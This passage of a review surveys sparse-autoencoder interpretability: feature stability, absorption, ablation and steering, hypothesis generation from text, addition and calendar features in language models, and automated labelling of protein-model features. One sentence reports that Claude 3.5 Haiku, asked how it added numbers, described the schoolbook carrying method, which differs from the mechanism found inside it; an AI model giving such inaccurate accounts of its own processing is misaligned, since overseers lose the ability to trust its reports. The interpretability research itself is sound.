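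In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live features common to three runs from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the features. The dictionaries they examined most closely kept only 1,699 live features out of 16,384, so the number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung instead tied each feature's encoder direction to its decoder direction, which made separate runs more similar and left almost no dead features.

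Features also become more stable with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of the features matched, and after 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction approached its final quality much sooner, so stopping at that point would leave many features that further training would replace. More data may not stabilize every feature, however. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

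### Could a real concept fail because it is rare?

If unfamiliar concepts tend to be rare, a test that rejects rare features could discard the most interesting ones. The GPT-2 results give some support to this worry, since the unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

Korznikov and colleagues showed more directly that autoencoders can miss real features because those features are rare. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, it recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. Three other types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9%, but they had also failed when the features were equally common, so rarity was not their only problem. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so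 no one could have told from the reconstruction that so many features were missing.

The reply to this objection is that a name has to refer to something other people can find. Suppose the supermarket's staff named feature 212, and a second run produced three features that each covered some of the forty photographs. Nobody could then tell which of the three the name referred to. This is a good reason not to name an unstable feature, but it doesn't show that nothing in the model corresponds to it.

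The supermarket could collect more photographs of the same kind and train again. A real pattern should become easier to recover as it becomes more common. Staff would have to choose the new photographs by source, such as the plantation that most of the forty bananas came from, because choosing photographs on which feature 212 was strong could make almost any direction look important.

Most unstable features are probably not hidden concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, which suggests that many unstable features respond to fragments of words. Removing unstable features also did little harm to the model's predictions. But these are averages, and a concept that matters on one page in ten thousand would barely affect them.

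### Changing the size of the dictionary

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell when a new feature captured something the smaller dictionary had missed, and rose when it duplicated what was already there.

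In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Other features in the larger dictionary were finer versions of features in the smaller one, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

Larger dictionaries can also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, and a blue square would activate two of them. A dictionary with room for nine could have one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. The sparsity rule favours the second dictionary, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

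Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. This autoencoder broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

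An unfamiliar feature in a large dictionary may therefore be a combination of familiar ones, and breaking it down this way is a good test. If the parts are recognisable and account for most of the direction, the feature is probably not a new concept. If they don't, the test doesn't settle whether it is new. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation among the directions, so even familiar features may not break down completely.

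Sparsity can also make a feature miss some instances of its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, this failure, called absorption, occurs when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal".

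Training favours this because it reduces the L1 penalty. Let *a* and *b* be perpendicular directions of length 1, with *a* representing "starts with S" and *b* everything else about "short". The activation for "short" is *a* + *b*. Separate features for *a* and *b* would each need a strength of 1, so the L1 penalty would apply to a total of 2. A single feature along *a* + *b* needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, and rebuilds the activation just as well. The autoencoder therefore has a lower training loss if it puts *a* into the "short" feature and switches off the "starts with S" feature for that word.

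Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it.

Absorption is especially misleading when nobody recognises the feature. Anyone who knows the alphabet can see that "short" is missing, but if a feature for an unknown kind of damage skipped all bananas with mould, a researcher might mistake the gap for part of the concept. Chanin and colleagues found the gaps with a probe trained on labelled words, but researchers can't label examples of a concept they have no name for. They suggest another clue from an artificial example, in which the decoder direction was still correct and only the encoder had learned the exception. Researchers could therefore look for inputs whose activations point strongly along a feature's decoder direction even though the feature is inactive.

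### A second network

A feature found in two separately trained networks is unlikely to be a quirk of one network's training. Directions in different networks are not directly comparable, so researchers have to compare how strongly features activate on the same inputs or convert the activations to a common form.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) takes the second approach. The researchers converted the activations of four language models, then trained one dictionary on all of them. On matching texts, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, an overlap of about 0.6 (shared features divided by features active in either model). The overlap was similar for a fifth model, OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary. One feature responded to words for nationalities in all the models examined.

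This is good evidence that a shared dictionary can work across models, but it isn't independent rediscovery, because the researchers had already put the activations into a common form and fitted a single dictionary to them. For a stricter test, the supermarket could train a second network from scratch, fit a separate dictionary to it, and look for a feature whose strength rises and falls with that of feature 212. It could then confirm the match on new photographs.

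A match would still not show that the feature tracks a property of bananas, because two networks trained on the same photographs could both learn to recognise the yellow lamp. A failure to match would also be hard to interpret. The second network may predict shelf life in another way, and a real property that only one network had learned to detect would fail this test by definition.

### Ablation and steering

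A feature may pass all these controls even though the network never uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activation and let the later layers run as usual. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, and steering adds more of it:

ablation: *x*′ = *x* − *z<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>*

steering: *x*′ = *x* + *αd<sub>i</sub>*

Here *x* is the activation, *z<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's strength, *d<sub>i</sub>* is its direction, and *α* is an amount the researcher chooses. Editing the original activation, instead of replacing it with the autoencoder's reconstruction, keeps reconstruction errors from affecting the result.

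Suppose ablating feature 212 adds a day to the predicted shelf life of the forty bananas, while removing a random direction of the same size barely changes it. The supermarket would know that the prediction depends on something along that direction. Joshi and colleagues point out that such a result supports a claim about the average effect of this edit on the inputs tested. It doesn't show that the feature is the only mechanism involved, or that the effect will be the same on new kinds of input.

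Changing a model's output by ablating a feature doesn't show that the feature is a single concept. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to answer that "short" starts with S. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The feature had combined two concepts, and only "starts with S" had produced the original effect. Korznikov and colleagues also found that their partly random dictionaries did as well as trained ones (0.73 compared with 0.72) on a test of whether editing features changes one attribute and leaves others alone.

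An ablation that changes nothing is ambiguous too, because another feature may carry the same information or the edit may come too late. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues could not use ablation to study first-letter information after layer 17, because by then the model had already copied it from the word's position to the position where it would answer.

Steering is harder to judge when a feature has no name. Jedryszek and Crook had a language model judge whether the steered text had moved towards the concept in the feature's description. By this measure, the weight penalty raised the success rate from 6.3% to 13.0%, but they had to exclude 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised dictionary because those had no valid description. A network with a measurable output avoids this problem. The supermarket could increase feature 212 by several amounts and record how the predicted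 shelf life changes, even if nobody can describe what the feature detects.

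## What unsupervised discovery has found in text and language models

Text is a good place to judge how unfamiliar a discovered concept is, because anyone can read the passages where its feature is strong. Most of the concepts researchers have found in text are already familiar, though some predict outcomes in ways earlier studies missed. The more unusual findings come from inside language models, where features can divide numbers and dates in ways that have no everyday name.

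### Which headlines people click

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that searches a collection of texts for qualities that predict an outcome. One of their collections came from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. For each article, the researchers paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates and looked for what distinguished the more successful ones.

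The method has three steps:

1. **Learn features.** A model from OpenAI turns each headline into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text. The researchers train sparse autoencoders on the embeddings without using the clicks. For the headlines, they used two small dictionaries with 288 features in total.
2. **Select features.** A regression predicts the clicks from the features, with a penalty that pushes most of the features' weights to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
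3. **Describe features.** GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a feature is strong and ten on which it is weak, and proposes a description that fits only the strong ones. It does this three times, and the researchers keep the description that works best on further examples.

Movva and colleagues tested the descriptions on headlines not used in the search. They had GPT-4o-mini mark which headlines fitted each description, then checked whether these marks predicted clicks, controlling for the other descriptions and correcting for the number of tests.

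They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar texts and labels the groups. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and describes its neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from examples. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each collection, and the table shows how many passed the test.

| Method | Headlines (clicks) | Restaurant reviews (rating) | Congressional speeches (party) |
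|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 |

Headlines got more clicks if they mentioned surprise or an embarrassing situation, and fewer if they contained a question for the reader or described something that helped a community. In speeches from the 2005–07 Congress, criticism of the Iraq war was associated with Democrats and the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" with Republicans. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so the phrase may reflect the majority's procedural duties more than its opinions. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to account for background variables, which could help with cases like this.

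Existing words can describe all of these concepts. To find out whether the links were new, Movva and colleagues compared them with earlier research. A well-known study of the speeches had listed 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. These phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 hypotheses from a longer run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. Of the 33, 28 remained predictive after the researchers controlled for the phrases. All 15 hypotheses about headlines also added predictive information beyond five that an earlier study had found with a language model.

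So the method found familiar concepts whose effect on an outcome was missing from the earlier studies. The novelty is modest, since an experienced editor could probably have guessed that surprise attracts clicks.

Other researchers have also found familiar patterns. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists differences between chatbots, such as how often they offer further help, add disclaimers or produce corrupted characters. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses Movva and colleagues' approach to find verbal cues that help identify AI-written text.

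### When a description inherits a feature's predictive power

HypotheSAEs selects features by how well they predict the outcome, but what it gives the researcher is a description. Movva and colleagues prove that if the description matches the feature closely enough, it must predict the outcome too. Let *Z* be 1 for texts on which the feature is active and 0 for the rest, and let *Ẑ* be 1 for texts that fit the description. For an outcome *Y* between 0 and 1, they measure predictive power by the difference in averages:

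*S*(*Z*) = |E[*Y* | *Z* = 1] − E[*Y* | *Z* = 0]|

They define *S*(*Ẑ*) in the same way. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description on which the feature is active, and recall is the share of texts with the feature active that fit the description. The theorem is

|*S*(*Ẑ*) − *S*(*Z*)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[*Ẑ* = 0], Pr[*Z* = 0])

Suppose a feature is active on a tenth of texts, and the outcome occurs in 60% of those and 40% of the others, a difference of 0.2. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so the description must produce a difference of at least 0.09. If they are both 0.8, the right-hand side is about 0.22, which is larger than 0.2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any difference.

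For 14 of the 15 successful headline hypotheses, the difference was between 0.09 and 0.16. A description would need precision and recall of roughly 0.9 to guarantee any effect of that size, so the test on new headlines is better evidence than the theorem.

A useful feature can be overlooked if its description is poor. GPT-4o described one feature of restaurant reviews as disputes over billing or refunds, and this description predicted ratings. In another attempt, it described the same feature as the restaurant's efforts to respond to a problem, and that description did not predict ratings.

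If no phrase describes a feature well, HypotheSAEs still returns its closest description. That description will probably fail the test on new texts, so the feature will drop out even if it predicts the outcome. This is more likely for subtle patterns because the prompt specifies "concrete attributes rather than abstract concepts".

### Testing every feature before describing any

In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), the economist Jacob Carlson reverses the last two steps, first testing every feature in a ready-made dictionary and then describing only those that pass. A feature can therefore count as a discovery before anyone has put it into words.

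With so many tests, chance matches can outnumber real effects. In Carlson's example, an experiment affects 100 of 10,000 features. Even if testing each feature at the usual 5% level caught all 100, 83% of the discoveries would be false. Carlson instead limits the chance of five or more false discoveries to 5%, and proves that this limit holds for large samples even when there are far more features than people.

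One application was to an experiment by Andre and colleagues, who told some Americans that pent-up demand from the pandemic was causing inflation. The next day, they asked people to explain inflation in their own words, and coded the answers by hand for 16 themes. Carlson tested 5,420 features on answers from 758 people and made 162 discoveries, including the original finding that the treatment group talked more about demand. Andre and colleagues had also found that this group mentioned an energy crisis less. Carlson found no drop in features for energy, but features for the war in Ukraine and for other countries were less common in the treatment group. Carlson also found increases in features for greed and for President Biden taking office, which the hand coding had missed.

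In another experiment, some professionals could use ChatGPT to write a work email. Carlson found that access to it led to fewer exclamation marks and more emails containing "I hope this email finds you well".

These concepts are all familiar, but Carlson's results also include features without a good description. Carlson's charts show only features whose descriptions are more than 75% accurate on new texts. In a third experiment, some people read a news article about inflation and others read about tourist attractions. Under the strictest test, which allows a 5% chance of even one false discovery, only three features remained, and none had a description that was that accurate. One was described as "the word 'a/an' before 'result'".

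These three features had the strongest statistical support in that experiment, yet they didn't qualify for the chart. They may be just fragments of phrasing, but a real concept that nobody could describe would be left out in the same way.

### An agent that searches without a dictionary

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) asked whether researchers need a dictionary to find the concepts in a text. They built HARP, a language-model agent that searches a database of 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B, each stored with the text around it. The agent receives the average activation for a passage, but not the passage itself. It looks up similar activations, guesses what theme their texts share, and averages some of those activations to get a direction for that theme. It then removes this direction from the original activation and repeats the process with what is left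 until it has five concepts.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a large public sparse autoencoder and with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They used 200 summaries of congressional bills and 200 Wikipedia passages. On each collection, HARP covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the passages' main content as the other two methods did. It did poorly on the bills at first because its database contained few legal documents, so the researchers added some. They point out that a dictionary would need retraining to benefit from added documents.

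The scoring rewards familiar answers. In one version, a language model judge compares each proposed concept with topics that people have assigned to the passage, and gives credit only if the concept is related to at least one of them. A method that found a real pattern no annotator had noticed would get no credit. In another version, the judge reads the passage instead of the human topics. This is more flexible, but the judge still has to recognise the concept from its description.

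HARP's instructions also steer it towards familiar answers, because its explanations are meant to resemble examples such as "Education", "Warfare" and "Castles". The experiment is therefore good evidence that retrieval can name the topic of a passage, but it was not a search for unfamiliar concepts. Balasubramanian and Feizi themselves call for benchmarks that require methods to find more than retrieval can.

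Movva and colleagues' evaluation has the same problem where it tests whether methods recover human-assigned topics. Their tests on clicks and party membership are fairer to unexpected ideas, because a hypothesis gets credit for predicting the outcome even if nobody had thought of it before, though it must still be stated in words.

### How language models add

Some features inside language models have no everyday name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does sums such as 36 + 59. The researchers replaced the model's MLP blocks with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates each block's computation using a few features at a time, then traced which features influenced the answer.

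The researchers plotted each feature's strength on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, because reading example texts is not much help with features that respond to sums. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it made answers ending in 5 more likely. Other features responded to the approximate size of the numbers, including the feature for roughly 40 plus roughly 50 that Peng and colleagues mention. A total near 92 and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

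To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features and observed how this changed later features and the answer. They also found the feature for 6 and 9 active outside explicit sums, for example when the model predicted the year of a journal volume from its number. This suggests that the feature is a reusable concept rather than a memorised response to one kind of question. But when they asked Claude how it had added the numbers, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

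The feature for 6 and 9 has no name either, but is just as easy to describe. The model's procedure is more surprising than the concept, since few people would add by estimating the total and separately looking up its last digit.

Studies of other models have found a similar division of labour. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that MLP layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly work out properties such as whether it is odd or even. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by combining rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock.

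The last digit of 36 + 59 shows how this could work. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, the 6 in 36 is at 216 degrees and the 9 in 59 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

### Days and months in a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension and cannot be split into simpler parts, without deciding beforehand what they would represent. A circle counts because its two coordinates depend on each other however one rotates the axes. Latitude and longitude would not count if they varied independently, because each could be a feature by itself. Dog breeds would not count either if each breed had its own direction and no two occurred together.

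Sparse autoencoders tend to break up a shape such as a circle. Two directions are enough to describe a circle, but both must be active for most points on it. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the dictionary is likely to contain many directions, each covering part of the circle. Engels and colleagues realised that these directions would be similar to one another, so clustering the dictionary could regroup them.

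"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped dictionary entries by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked for circles in plots of the results. It also computed two scores for how hard each shape was to split. GPT-2 had circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

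Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used the circles to solve problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. They intervened on the circles and concluded that the models used them to calculate the answers. They also reported that the circle for days represented time continuously, with times early in a day shifted towards the previous day and late times towards the next.

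In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute the last point. They moved an activation in Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle at an early layer. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Times of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Moving an activation around the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but moving it in another direction changed the prediction by one or two hours.

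The days of the week are a familiar concept, and only their circular arrangement inside the model was a discovery. Gupta and colleagues found that activations from ordinary text cluster around the seven days and leave the spaces between them largely empty. The dispute is still relevant to unfamiliar concepts, because a researcher who saw the circle might suppose that a point between Tuesday and Wednesday represented something we have no word for.

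Engels and colleagues' scores do not depend on knowing what a shape represents, so researchers could also use them to find an unfamiliar one. The team easily recognised days and months because they could colour each point by the word it came from. A shape whose points came from unrelated words would be much harder to interpret.

### Why so few strange concepts?

One explanation is that people wrote the data. Writers mention surprise in headlines because they know what surprise is, and the outcomes in these studies are also human reactions, such as clicking on a headline or giving a restaurant two stars. But a model can learn things from human writing that the writers never put into words. Few people write about adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, yet Claude learned a feature for it, presumably because the correct sums all end in 5.

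Another explanation is that strange concepts exist but the need for an English label removes them. Movva and colleagues measured how much predictive power they lost at each step of their method, which gives a rough test of this:

- **Speeches.** They lost nothing when they replaced the 20 selected features with descriptions. The only loss came from using 20 features instead of all 4,096.
- **Restaurant reviews.** Most of the loss came from the descriptions, which explained 6 percentage points less of the variation in ratings than the features did. Some of this may be because a description either fits or doesn't, whereas a feature has a strength.
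- **Headlines.** The largest loss came before labelling. The AUC fell by 0.08 when they replaced the embeddings with the autoencoder's features.

Labels therefore seem to lose little information about the features that best predict these outcomes. This is evidence that those features are familiar, but weaker evidence about the thousands of features that the method never selected. The headline result also shows that the dictionary missed some of what predicts clicks. Some of what it missed could be unfamiliar, and better labels would not recover it.

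The models may also represent few strange concepts, but these studies can't show this because most of them searched small dictionaries or reported only what they could describe. Carlson's method could provide better evidence because it tests features before describing them. Researchers could list the features that pass the statistical test but have the worst descriptions, check them on new data, and study the texts behind them by hand.

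## Describing features in existing words, and how the description is scored

A feature with a poor description may represent an unfamiliar concept, so these features are a natural place to look for one, but the description may also be poor for other reasons. Language models usually write the descriptions and often grade them, so the grades depend on which concepts those models can identify and describe.

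### How a language model labels a feature

Later work has followed the method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used in 2023 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 with GPT-4, a much larger model. They showed GPT-4 passages with a neuron's activation marked on every token and asked for a short description. They then gave GPT-4 the description and test passages without the activations, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

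Guessing a number for every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an open pipeline for labelling very large dictionaries, with five scoring methods that use less compute. Another way to save compute is to ask a language model only whether a description fits an input, as Movva and colleagues did with headlines.

Two labellers can give the same feature completely different labels. Neuronpedia, a website that displays features from public dictionaries, lists two labels for one GPT-2 feature. GPT-3.5 described it as terms for academic disciplines and expertise, while GPT-4o mini described it as text that is empty or marks the end of the content. Both labels sound plausible, so they need testing on new text.

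### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose feature 212 is active on 40 of 1,000 banana photographs, and a language model labels it "bruised near the stem". Staff check all 1,000 and find that the label fits 50 of them, including 30 of the 40. The label's precision is therefore 30/50 = 0.6, and its recall is 30/40 = 0.75. The F1 score combines them and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

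Simple accuracy would be misleading here. The label gives the right answer for 970 photographs, or 97%, but a label that fitted no photograph at all would be right about 960. (Studies of protein models often treat the feature as a detector of the label, which swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 the same.)

If the language model had written "brown marks" instead, the label would have fit all 40 active photographs and 360 of the others. The table compares the two labels on three tests. In the second test, "bruised near the stem" fits none of the ten inactive photographs and "brown marks" fits four.

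| Label | Fits, out of the ten strongest | F1 on the ten strongest and ten inactive | F1 on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruised near the stem | 8 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Brown marks | 10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |

The vague label scores highest on the ten strongest photographs alone. Adding ten inactive photographs puts it slightly behind. Only the full collection shows that the label is wrong nine times out of ten when it predicts that the feature is active.

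Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in Boltz-1, an open-source network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Some features fire on one kind of amino acid only in particular surroundings. For example, a feature may fire on a histidine only when it helps to hold a zinc atom. "Histidine" is a vague label for such a feature because it also fits many histidines on which the feature does not fire.

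On random stretches of protein, labels of this kind had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the features' activations. The median rose to 0.47 when half of the test stretches were those with the strongest activations. That is about three times the average of 0.15 for GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons.

Some labels are too vague to test. Neuronpedia labels a feature of Llama 3.1 8B as "specific attributes or characteristics in various contexts", which would fit almost any text.

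### The nearest familiar word

A labeller can use only existing words. Suppose feature 212 tracks a kind of cold damage that nobody has distinguished from bruising. Many of the damaged bananas darken near the stem, so the language model writes "bruised near the stem", and the label gets an F1 of 0.67. Staff would probably treat the 30 mismatches as errors and assign the feature to a concept they already had. People can therefore miss an unfamiliar concept when the label's score is middling as well as when it is low.

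A low score is also ambiguous. The feature could be noise, a real pattern that nobody can describe, a mixture of unrelated things, or a pattern with a good name that the labeller missed.

### Labels for 16,384 protein features

The research institute Biohub released a protein language model called ESMC in May 2026, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). ESMC learned by filling in hidden amino acids in 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub trained many dictionaries on its activations but wrote labels for only one, which has 16,384 features from a late layer of the largest version, ESMC-6B. A larger dictionary might have split some of these features, for instance replacing one feature for all metal-binding sites with one for each type of metal, as Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* explains.

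Yoo's *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides about Biohub's preprint, describes how a team of GPT-5 agents wrote and checked the labels. For each feature, the agents started with the proteins on which it was strongest in Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-reviewed protein entries. They repeatedly proposed and tested descriptions, using several splits of the data and held-out examples to guard against descriptions that fit only the examples they came from.

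Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes a pipeline that "maps features onto known biology from protein databases". The pipeline does not prevent its agents from describing a feature with the nearest familiar word, because they worked from proteins that people had already studied.

The table of labels, *ESMC SAE Features*, suggests how much this could matter by listing each feature's greatest strength in Swiss-Prot and in UniRef90, a far larger database. Feature 7 reaches 20.4 in UniRef90 and 16.9 in Swiss-Prot, so the agents could see it at close to full strength. Feature 1 reaches 18.8 in UniRef90, but only 12.9 on its strongest Swiss-Prot protein and 7.8 on its fourth strongest, so the agents had to describe it mostly from proteins on which it reached less than half its UniRef90 maximum.

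Feature 7 also has a more precise label than feature 1. Feature 7 peaks at every seventh residue of a coiled coil, a rope-like structure of intertwined helices, at a position that faces outwards. Anyone with a protein's sequence and structure could check this. The label for feature 1 covers flexible segments of secreted and cell-surface proteins, and also a minority of animal proteins that bind fats.

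Feature 9 is harder to judge. It is active on about a quarter of the proteins in UniRef90, and its label lists collagen repeats, membrane-spanning helices, and stretches rich in proline and glycine. The feature may be a mixture, or the agents may have listed familiar examples of a single physical pattern that has no name. Features 7 and 9 are each among the other's ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary, and both respond to regular structures along a chain, which weakly suggests a single pattern.

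In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) count the labels in each of 14 categories. The largest are structural motifs, with 3,096 features, and sites that bind other molecules, with 2,984. The 11 categories they name cover all but 271 features (1.7%). A pipeline designed to match features to known biology could produce similar counts even if ESMC had learned much that is unfamiliar, so the counts don't show that it has learned almost nothing unfamiliar.

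Biohub used the features to build the *ESM Atlas*, a map of about 6.8 billion proteins grouped into 7.7 million clusters by how similar their features are. Users can read the feature labels to see what neighbouring proteins have in common. In *Behind the Model*, an interview by the laboratory software company Benchling, Sal Candido of Biohub gives the example of TMEM65, a protein linked to mitochondrial disease. Its features resembled those of proteins that carry ions across membranes, and experiments have since confirmed that it exchanges sodium for calcium. Existing words were enough in this case because TMEM65's role was unknown but the function itself was already familiar from other proteins.

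Candido also says that AI agents make "pretty good hypotheses" about an uncharacterised protein when given the labels of its active features, but he gives no figures. He thinks ESMC has probably learned some biology that scientists don't know yet. If he is right, labels that refer to known biology are a poor way to find what ESMC has learned beyond it.

Hu and colleagues used the features to predict which of 161 classes a microbial enzyme belonged to. The simplest version was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a method based on short fragments of sequence and 80.5% for BLASTp, a standard search for similar proteins. They then used the features' labels to explain the predictions, but warned that the labels might contain errors. The accuracy figures are evidence for the features but not the labels, because shuffling the labels would not change the predictions.

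### Turning labels into predictions

In an August 2026 study of Boltz-1, Jedryszek and Crook tested the feature labels themselves. They checked separately whether a feature's examples share a pattern, whether a language model can describe the pattern, and whether the description makes correct predictions. They sampled 150 of the less frequently active features from a dictionary of 2,048, and 141 were suitable for testing.

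For the first question, they used an intruder test developed by Paulo and Belrose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given five stretches of protein, each 33 residues long with some residues highlighted. In four of them, the feature fired on the highlighted residues. The fifth was an intruder, centred on a different feature's peak. Claude had to pick the intruder from the five without seeing any description, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Each feature had about 40 trials and passed if Claude was right in at least half of them. Seventeen features passed.

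Jedryszek and Crook tried the test on 20 features that they knew each tracked a single kind of amino acid, and Claude scored 17%. They had limited its answers to 16 tokens, and the score rose to 97% when they allowed 512. Without those known features, they could not have told whether the low score came from a faulty test or from meaningless features.

They also tried saving money by testing only features that reappeared when they trained the dictionary from other random starts.

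| | All features | Only features that reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 141 | 17 |
| Passed | 17 | 9 |
| Total cost of the intruder test | $28.76 | $2.94 |
| Cost per passing feature | $1.69 | $0.33 |

These costs exclude training the extra dictionaries, which would probably have cost more than testing all 141 features. The filter also removed some of the most interesting results. Five of the passing features corresponded to sites where a protein carries out its function, such as binding zinc, and the filter kept only one of them. This directly supports the worry that a stability test can discard real concepts.

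Claude wrote a one-sentence description of each feature in a separate request. Jedryszek and Crook split each description into a claim about the kind of amino acid and a claim about its surroundings, then tested both against databases. For example, a feature described as firing on histidines that hold zinc should fire unusually often at recorded zinc-binding sites.

Jedryszek and Crook tested each claim about a residue's surroundings against other residues of the same kind. For example, one feature was described as firing on the histidine in the HRD motif, a sequence of three amino acids found in enzymes called kinases. Just over half of the histidines on which it fired were in this motif, which is 114 times the rate for histidines in general. Compared with all residues, the figure would have been 4,516 times, but much of that would only have reflected the feature's preference for histidine.

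All 17 claims about amino acids held, as expected, since Claude had seen which residues were highlighted. Of the 16 testable claims about surroundings, 11 held. One failed claim was "proline at structural boundaries". The feature fired on 86.5% of all prolines, so "at structural boundaries" was an embellishment. Two other claims failed in tests that had only four and seven residues in the claimed surroundings, too few to refute the descriptions.

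Claude had also seen database notes about some of the proteins when it wrote the descriptions, so the test was not fully independent. Removing those proteins changed none of the results. But all the patterns the study confirmed were already well known, and it could not have confirmed a pattern missing from the databases. Testing a prediction about such a pattern might require a laboratory experiment.

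### Tests that need no label

The intruder test was meant to avoid the limits of a labeller's vocabulary, but Claude relied mainly on the most familiar pattern, the identity of the highlighted amino acids. This may be partly because Claude was instructed to start there. A simple rule that compared only the kinds of amino acid highlighted was right in 36.3% of trials, slightly better than Claude's 34.3%. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid was the same as in the other four stretches, Claude did no better than guessing. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using more intruders that match in this way. They did not test human judges.

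The supermarket could run a similar test with people. Staff would study 20 photographs on which feature 212 is active and 20 on which it is not, with no label for the feature, and then sort 40 new ones, half of them active. Someone guessing would get 28 or more right less than 1% of the time. If staff did that well, they must have learned something that predicts the feature, even if they couldn't say what.

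But staff might only have learned to look for bruises. To find out, the supermarket could repeat the test with photographs that all show bruising near the stem, half of which activate the feature. If the feature tracks only bruising, staff should do no better than chance. If they can still sort the photographs, the label is incomplete. This is the same reasoning as comparing histidines with other histidines, and it applies even when a label scores fairly well.

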